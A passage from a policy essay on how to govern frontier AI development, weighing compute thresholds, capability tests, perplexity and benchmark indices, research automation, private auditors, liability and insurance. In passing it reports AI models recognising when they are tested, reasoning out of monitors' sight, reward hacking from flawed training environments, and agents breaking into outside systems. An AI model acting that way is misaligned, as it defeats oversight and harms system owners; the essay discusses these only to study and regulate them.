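Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. He thinks a developer with no internal speed limit might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. Computing would still matter a great deal, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, but a law that applies to each run separately would miss most of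 that computing.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. McCandlish believes this would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it trains its models more efficiently, though he admits that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures. IT之家 also reports his claim that relying on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This claim is hard to assess because the models involved were OpenAI's, and large developers usually keep secret how much compute they use.

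Lowering the compute threshold would help for only a limited time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months. If it improves sixfold, that takes about 15 months. By comparison, the AI Act's fines for model developers took 26 months to come into force. A lower threshold would also cover more companies that are far from the frontier, especially as chips get cheaper, so an agency would need the power to change the threshold and a good reason for each new number.

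### Dangerous-capability tests

A regulator could instead test directly for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy, ranks these abilities as High or Critical. In the 2025 version, a High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High hacking capability, as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model. It began offering Astra to selected customers two days later. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

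A law would have to specify whether the August or the September date counts. If the trigger is a demonstrated ability, a developer has little reason to look hard for it. The trigger could instead be a failure to rule the ability out, but then a developer has to show that the ability is absent, and cautious companies would reach the threshold earlier than careless ones. For the most serious harms, the second, stricter trigger seems right to me, but it needs an outside check on what each company has ruled out and how.

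Anthropic's chemical and biological levels depend even more on judgement. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Two competent assessors could read the same results and disagree about what counts as novel. Testers also cannot run the decisive experiment, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks.

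A test that finds no successful attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who can run the model many thousands of times will see several successes.

Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's full ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, this estimate would not have shown whether the model had passed it. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower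 bound of 16 hours.

Outsiders can at least repeat a test, provided they get the same access as the developer's staff. The European Commission already has the power to do this for models on the EU market. It would still need people who can write harder tests as quickly as models pass the old ones.

### Perplexity

In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. This approach does not depend on anyone writing new tests. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

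Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Developers calculate it on text kept out of the training data. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The developer takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages −ln *p* over the whole text. This average is the cross-entropy loss, *L*. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, so the two rise and fall together. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

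Pachocki gave his figures as log-perplexity. The third column below converts them into the typical probability the model assigned to the right token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
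| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | A run of new results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Small differences in prediction accompany enormous differences in ability. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. That is a reason to watch the score, because it may fall before anyone has thought to test for a new danger. It also means that a limit at 0.70 would be an educated guess.

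The window may be close. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Another drop of about the same size would give OpenAI a model with a loss of 0.70.

Pachocki lists four problems with his own proposal. Developers use different test data and different training data, and each difference makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also does not measure advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without improving their score.

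Pachocki's remaining caveat is that no text is perfectly predictable, so the loss has an unknown floor. The position of that floor matters for anyone setting limits at regular intervals. If it were 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13% of the loss that could still be removed. If it were 0.60, the same step would remove 38%. He expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor.

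Outsiders cannot currently reproduce OpenAI's figures, because Pachocki measured them on the company's internal codebase. The score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a new method divided the same text into 10% fewer tokens, and the model predicted the text equally well overall, the loss per token would rise by about 11%, for example from 0.90 to 1.00. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the graph may not correct for this. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

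Microsoft's AI chief also objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping its own secret text and scoring every model on it per character instead of per token. The regulator would have to replace the text regularly, and a model trained mostly on code would still look worse on a collection of novels.

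### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published the company's own curve, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, Kaplan set each model's loss beside its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

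| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. (The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out.)

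Pachocki had already conceded the general point, but the size of the gap is damaging. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have concluded that little was happening during the years when reasoning models arrived. A regulator could also make the opposite error, since METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a similar acceleration in ECI.

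Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have to meet it as a target. 机器之心 lists ways a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Customers do not choose a product for its loss, so a bad score does the developer almost no commercial harm. To get a bad score on ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

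ECI may be a little less reliable than that suggests, because its scores depend on how the tester sets up the model. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones. A developer facing a limit could choose a weaker set-up for the official test.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase points by any means. His evidence is automated audits of four recent models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

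Four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score. Kaplan also acknowledges that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, though he expects monitoring models to improve at the same time.

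According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: capability scores after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors based at the company would check the results, and developers would wait before using a new model to build its successor.

One good reason to combine the measures is that they become available at different times. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when it could still hold back. It can calculate ECI only once the model exists, and by then the model may already have acted as an agent inside the company. A summary of Anthropic's methods, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A rule that applied when either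 measure passed its limit would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

On the published figures, an ECI limit would restrict Anthropic first, which is some evidence against the suspicion that each company chooses the measure that favors it. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for its best released model and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

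### Automation of AI research

The higher capability threshold also covers AI that drives its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far this has gone, and the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

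Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that these figures suggest a helpful technology but not a "great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He has a point, because lines of code are a poor measure of research.

In September, Anthropic published three better measures of the pace of frontier development, according to El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo de que su IA se desarrolle*. On its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

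AI can do a large share of the work in a research project while speeding the project up only modestly. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the project's time and AI makes the coding five times faster. The project then takes 68% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be only about 1.7 times, because people would still have to choose the experiments, wait for the chips and interpret the results.

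Outside estimates from early 2026 were in this range. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. These are informed guesses, and more capable models have come out since.

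A deeper problem with counting AI's share of the work, raised in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI changes what work a company does. If agents run thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share goes up even if the agents learn very little from them.

METR has tried to measure the contribution from outside. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an entry that contestants had already optimised heavily.

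GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Outsiders can repeat this experiment, a considerable advantage over the companies' internal figures. But it covers one small, much-studied problem, and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

A regulator could also look for acceleration in the results. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI systems of that time could do very little research, so the acceleration was presumably mostly the work of people.

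Anthropic's unreleased models may be improving faster than 14 points a year. Their AECI scores rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, a gain that would take nine months at that rate. This evidence comes from three models and Anthropic's own version of the index, so the faster pace could easily be due to chance.

Even if a jump in capability were real, a regulator could not tell from the jump alone what had caused it. When Mythos Preview performed well above the earlier trend, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly" (quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*) because the details of the research were sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. OpenAI likewise attributes most of the steep fall in its loss in 2026 to long-term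 research and investment in computing, although Pachocki says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

Pachocki fears that AI will start finding better pretraining algorithms, which could bring many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and that every doubling of research effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency, which in turn supply more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, leading to what many researchers call an intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows. A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back progress in either case.

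Nobody can yet measure *r* well, and a regulator could not infer it from a capability index until the loop was already running. The share of research that AI leads is a cruder measure, but it would probably change earlier. An increase in that share from under 1% to 26% in six months deserves an outside check, even if progress has not doubled.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would avoid most of these measurements by regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models. Under their proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025 as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the rules would cover a company once it spent enough on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

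Financial supervisors similarly examine how a large bank is run, without waiting for a single loan to pass a limit. Applied to AI, this approach would cover a company's security and research practices, the models it is testing, and those it never sells. It would also fit how developers now spend money. A model that costs a few tens of millions of dollars to train may look unimportant by itself, but the experiments behind it can cost far more, and they all count towards the company's total.

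California adopted part of the idea in SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company still has to train a model above 10^26 FLOP to count as a frontier developer. Revenue is a strange test because a laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones could stay below the revenue threshold indefinitely. Research spending is a better guide, but a company might describe some of it as something else or divide it among affiliates, so the law would have to count spending across the whole corporate group.

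Falling costs are the more serious weakness of relying on spending. If efficiency gains continue, a small company could eventually match today's most capable systems for much less than $1 billion, and published research or stolen weights would make that easier. Spending is most useful for identifying which companies are likely to reach a dangerous capability first, and a regulator would still need tests for the companies that follow.

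Officials also cannot use spending to decide when to use their reserve powers, since a company does not suddenly become more dangerous when its spending reaches a billion dollars. They can use it to decide which companies' loss curves, test results and research records to examine. Someone would then have to do this from inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Those evaluators could test an internal model before the developer used it to help build its successor.

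## Could licensed private auditors, insurers and courts do the regulating?

A national agency struggles to hire people who understand frontier models, and its rules take years to write. Licensed private regulators, insurers and courts might avoid some of those problems. In 2026, California and Illinois passed laws on private auditing of AI developers, and six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

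### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the private sector had much more money and talent than government. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they pointed out that Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They wanted some of the private sector's money and engineers to go into inventing better ways to regulate.

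In their design, government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leaves the methods open. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods would achieve the outcomes. Every developer must buy the services of one of them. That regulator writes the detailed requirements, inspects the developer's data and can fine the developer. Government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

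Developers can change regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on safety, because government holds them all to the same outcomes. This separates the scheme from self-regulation, in which a company decides for itself what is safe enough. Clark and Hadfield also expected it to make the government's job smaller, since officials might watch 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies. (Frontier AI would lose that advantage, as there are only a handful of developers to watch in the first place.)

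A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, which would help overcome the territorial limits of a national agency. As a precedent, medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one private auditor's report on a manufacturer. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, though Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say how well the audits worked.

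#### The drone example

Their detailed example is about commercial drones. A very slight change to an image can fool the model that interprets it. In one demonstration, such a change made a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with near certainty. An attacker might use a similar trick on a delivery drone.

In the example, an aviation agency or a city decides how often such attacks may succeed. Drone makers and delivery companies may then use only software whose developer answers to a licensed regulator. The regulator keeps a secret collection of attacks and tries them on each model before deployment. It can also advise the developer on training the model to resist them. If the developer moves to a competing regulator, the old one hands over its test sets and results so that switching is easy. San Francisco could accept a regulator that Los Angeles had licensed. Officials check the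 regulators by staging their own attacks.

This thought experiment concerns an easy case. A city has many drones, so officials could count successful attacks and compare one regulator's clients with another's. The city can also survive a drone crash and learn from it.

Clark and Hadfield warned that a market for private regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. Each regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing some. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average and would lose half its income if one left.

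Competition between regulators can also fail in a larger market. Under a 2007 law, approved bodies regulate lawyers in England and Wales, supervised by a public overseer. There were nine of these bodies when Clark and Hadfield wrote. Lawyers could hardly switch between them, because each regulated a separate professional title with its own training. The regulators mostly kept their old methods.

### What American lawmakers adopted

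California's SB 813 started out much closer to a regulatory market than it ended up. According to the bill summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

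The final bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, dropped that protection. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the victim has no presumption to overcome.

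The presumption had been the main reason for a developer to pay for certification. But it would have been only as trustworthy as the certifier, and a lenient certifier could have shielded a careless developer in court. Dropping it protected victims but removed most of the demand for audits. Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law the first framework of its kind in the nation, though nobody in California is currently required to buy the service it covers.

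AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone selling an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the state. A registered auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who worked for the developer on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but under the signed law they could start the day after the audit ends.

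AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards exist for checking who can log in to a server, but not for deciding whether a model that can recognise when it is being tested would behave the same way when it isn't. The law therefore leaves the hardest questions to auditors' own judgement.

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audit duty covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts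 AI Safety Law*, 2026). From then on, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls.

A large part of complying with the Act is writing a safety framework and following it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the risks of using models internally among the subjects a framework must address, so the audit can reach models that the developer has not released. This improves on product law. But the developer still decides what to promise in its framework, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a very weak one. Clark and Hadfield would instead have government set the outcome.

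Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The European Commission could fine the same company up to $600 million.

The federal arrangement is weaker still. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again,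 and a committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings.

The accord asks companies to make sure their models do not break into systems in unintended ways, a sensible request after the summer's incidents. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves, but the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

| Scheme | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Who picks the auditor? | Who can impose sanctions? |
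|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | The private regulator, on developers; government, on private regulators |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants one | The state agency can withdraw an auditor's designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | The developer | The state agency can strike off an auditor and refer it to the Attorney General |
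| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The Attorney General, with fines of up to $3 million |
| White House Accord | Only by voluntary promise | The developer | Nobody outside the company |

### The client pays the auditor

Developers choose and pay their auditors under all five schemes. SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result of the assessment, but an auditor that writes a damning report can still lose next year's contract, and in an industry with so few clients it may not find another client.

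Credit rating agencies are the standard warning against relying on private auditors. Investors originally paid them for an opinion on whether a borrower would repay. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Meanwhile, regulators were writing ratings into the rules for banks and pension funds, so a borrower often needed a good rating to sell its bonds. Enron was highly rated until it went bankrupt in 2001. In 2008, the agencies abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top rating to junk.

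Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that competition made matters worse. They cite evidence that after errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could do little about it because a 2006 law prohibited it from regulating the substance of ratings. A threat to withdraw an agency's approval was also hardly credible, because so many rules relied on ratings.

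Clark and Hadfield answer that rating agencies failed because nobody supervised them properly. They draw the same lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification. A government investigation had already found that one federal inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this kind of delegated work at manufacturers and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

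This answer is right, but it makes the scheme much less appealing. To notice when a private regulator is too lenient, government needs staff who can judge a safety test for a frontier model, and those are the people it could not hire for a national agency. It would still need some of them, though fewer than an agency would, and they could compare the work of several regulators.

A government could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing each developer's auditor itself, paying the auditor from a levy on the industry, and not letting the developer dismiss an auditor it dislikes. This would remove the competition for clients that Clark and Hadfield hoped would drive innovation, though that loss may be small in a market with only a handful of clients.

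### How much power can a private body have?

The clearest American example of a powerful private regulator is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It is a nonprofit corporation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects and fines them, and can expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay private-sector salaries and update its rules without waiting for Congress.

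In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA had opened a fast-track proceeding in which an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a company out of business on its own authority. Under American constitutional law, a private body may help a federal agency regulate but must remain subordinate to it.

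The ruling was preliminary, and the court let the proceeding continue. FINRA still writes rules and issues fines. The Supreme Court also accepted private help in a 2025 case on telephone subsidies, in which a private company did the calculations and the federal agency kept the final decision.

For AI, expulsion is the power a regulator would most need to use quickly. If a private regulator discovered that a developer's agents were attacking outside computers, it would want to stop them that day. But under a federal law, it might have to ask an agency first, and that agency would need someone available who understood the problem. A statute could allow for this by having the private body raise the alarm and giving a public official the power to issue an emergency order. State laws raise different constitutional questions, and SB 813 avoids most of them because its auditors have no power over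 developers.

### What liability can and cannot deter

Courts can make developers careful without a licensing scheme or a test suite. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own systems better than any official does. Liability also covers a gap in the EU's AI Act, whose rules start when a model is released. If an AI agent damages someone's computers, that person can sue whether the agent was part of a product on sale or an internal test.

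To win an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult if nobody, including the developer, knows what would have prevented the accident. A court or legislature could instead apply strict liability, as American law does to blasting with explosives. The developer would then have to pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been.

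Even strict liability cannot make a company bear the full cost of a harm larger than the company is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the firm cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected cost is at most $1 billion a year, and other people bear the remaining $9 billion.

This changes what the firm is willing to do. Suppose it could remove the risk completely by spending $3 billion a year on safety. Society would be $7 billion a year better off. The firm would save at most $1 billion in expected liability, so a board that considered only the money would refuse. The same firm would still have a good reason to prevent smaller accidents:

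| Loss if the accident happens | Expected harm per year at 0.1% | Most the firm can expect to pay per year | Share it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

A smaller developer has even less to lose. A company worth $1 billion that ran the same 0.1% risk would expect to pay at most $1 million a year, whatever the size of the disaster. If efficiency gains let small companies build dangerous systems, liability alone will deter them less than it deters larger ones.

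#### Compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, argued for strict liability and compulsory insurance for developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Insurance guarantees victims a source of money if the developer goes bankrupt. It also makes the developer pay for risk before any accident, through its premiums. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices. If no insurer will cover a project, the developer cannot go ahead, so the requirement works much like a licence.

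An insurance mandate would have the most effect on small companies. If the company worth $1 billion had to carry $100 billion of cover, the expected payout at a 0.1% risk would rise from $1 million a year to about $100 million, and its premium would have to reflect that. For the firm worth $1 trillion, the same policy would raise the amount available to victims only from $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

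Insurers could not write a policy for the full $10 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had well under $1 trillion of capital between them in 2025. Insurers also set premiums from records of past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. One failure could hit thousands of policyholders at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. A legislature that required $10 trillion of cover would in effect prohibit the activity, and it ought to make that decision openly.

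#### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a disaster could leave it unable to pay.

In the example, $9 billion of expected harm goes unpaid each year. Suppose the fault that could cause the catastrophe also causes a minor accident, with $10 million of damage, in one year out of ten. To recover the $9 billion, a court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages for each minor accident. The firm could afford that, but the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and this award would be 9,000 times. Legislation might help, though the limit is constitutional.

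The method also depends on near misses being common enough. The firm cannot pay more than $1 trillion for any one near miss, so recovering an average of $9 billion a year requires near misses in at least 0.9% of years, about nine times as often as the catastrophe itself. This would be a modest requirement if capability rose gradually, but there would be no earlier case to bring if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

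A developer that expected a $90 billion bill for a near miss would also have a strong reason to conceal it. Australia, after all, found out about the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. Near-miss damages would need mandatory reporting, and penalties large enough that concealment would cost more than reporting.

#### A public backstop

Government could also cover losses too large for insurers. The United States has done something similar for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance and then share further losses among themselves, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, their liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

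A government backstop pays victims, but it makes developers more careful only if they are charged for it. In the example, the correct fee for the uncovered $9 trillion would be $9 billion a year. If the government provided the cover for free, the firm would still bear only $1 billion of expected harm and would have no new reason to spend $3 billion on safety.

The fee can only be as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. It would be $900 million if the annual risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and $90 billion if the risk were 1%. No one can currently say which of these risk levels is closest for a frontier developer. Officials would have to study the company's models and safeguards to make a decent estimate, so the backstop would need much the same inspectors as a national agency. Payments also cannot compensate people who have died in a pandemic.

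### What would still work above the threshold

Above the higher capability threshold, government loses the feedback that Clark and Hadfield's central mechanism depends on. In the drone example, government can revoke a bad regulator's licence because it can count successful attacks. It cannot count catastrophes in the same way, because they would be rare even under a bad regulator. Suppose five developers operate for ten years. If a good private regulator keeps the yearly risk at each of them to 0.1%, there is about a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens. If a bad one lets the risk rise to 1%, the chance is still about 60%, so government could easily mistake the bad regulator for a good one.

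Officials would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods, such as how they test containment and what they do when a model cheats. To do that, officials would need their own view of which methods work, which is the job they had hoped to delegate. Clark and Hadfield's model is still useful for narrower risks with measurable results, including those from many ordinary uses of AI in cars, banks and hospitals.

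Auditors can still establish facts, such as whether a test environment was cut off from the internet, whether the developer kept complete logs, whether staff acted on warnings, and whether the company reported its incidents. They don't need a settled test for superintelligence to do this. A competent outsider with access to OpenAI's records might have noticed the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but an annual visit would probably have been too late, which is an argument for embedded evaluators.

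Liability and insurance also remain useful for accidents that a company could pay for and survive, including break-ins like the summer's and perhaps even the hijacking of the internet that Amodei fears. They can help with larger dangers too, since better containment prevents small escapes and may prevent some big ones. But they help only where the small and big escapes have the same cause, and a developer could become very good at avoiding lawsuits while a rarer and much worse risk grew.

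For losses beyond that range, someone has to be able to stop the work before the harm occurs. Insurers can refuse cover and auditors can refuse to sign, but under the laws of 2026 the developer can still carry on training. Illinois can fine it $3 million for breaking the Act. A law that made a refusal binding would have to specify what the developer must stop doing and what it must show before it can start again.

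## Should the law limit how fast developers move past each threshold?

A pacing law, which limits how fast capabilities grow, would make such a refusal binding. Developers could keep building more capable models, but before each step they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. A pause, by contrast, would stop all developers regardless of their safeguards.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have put the time to good use. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous ones. But current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

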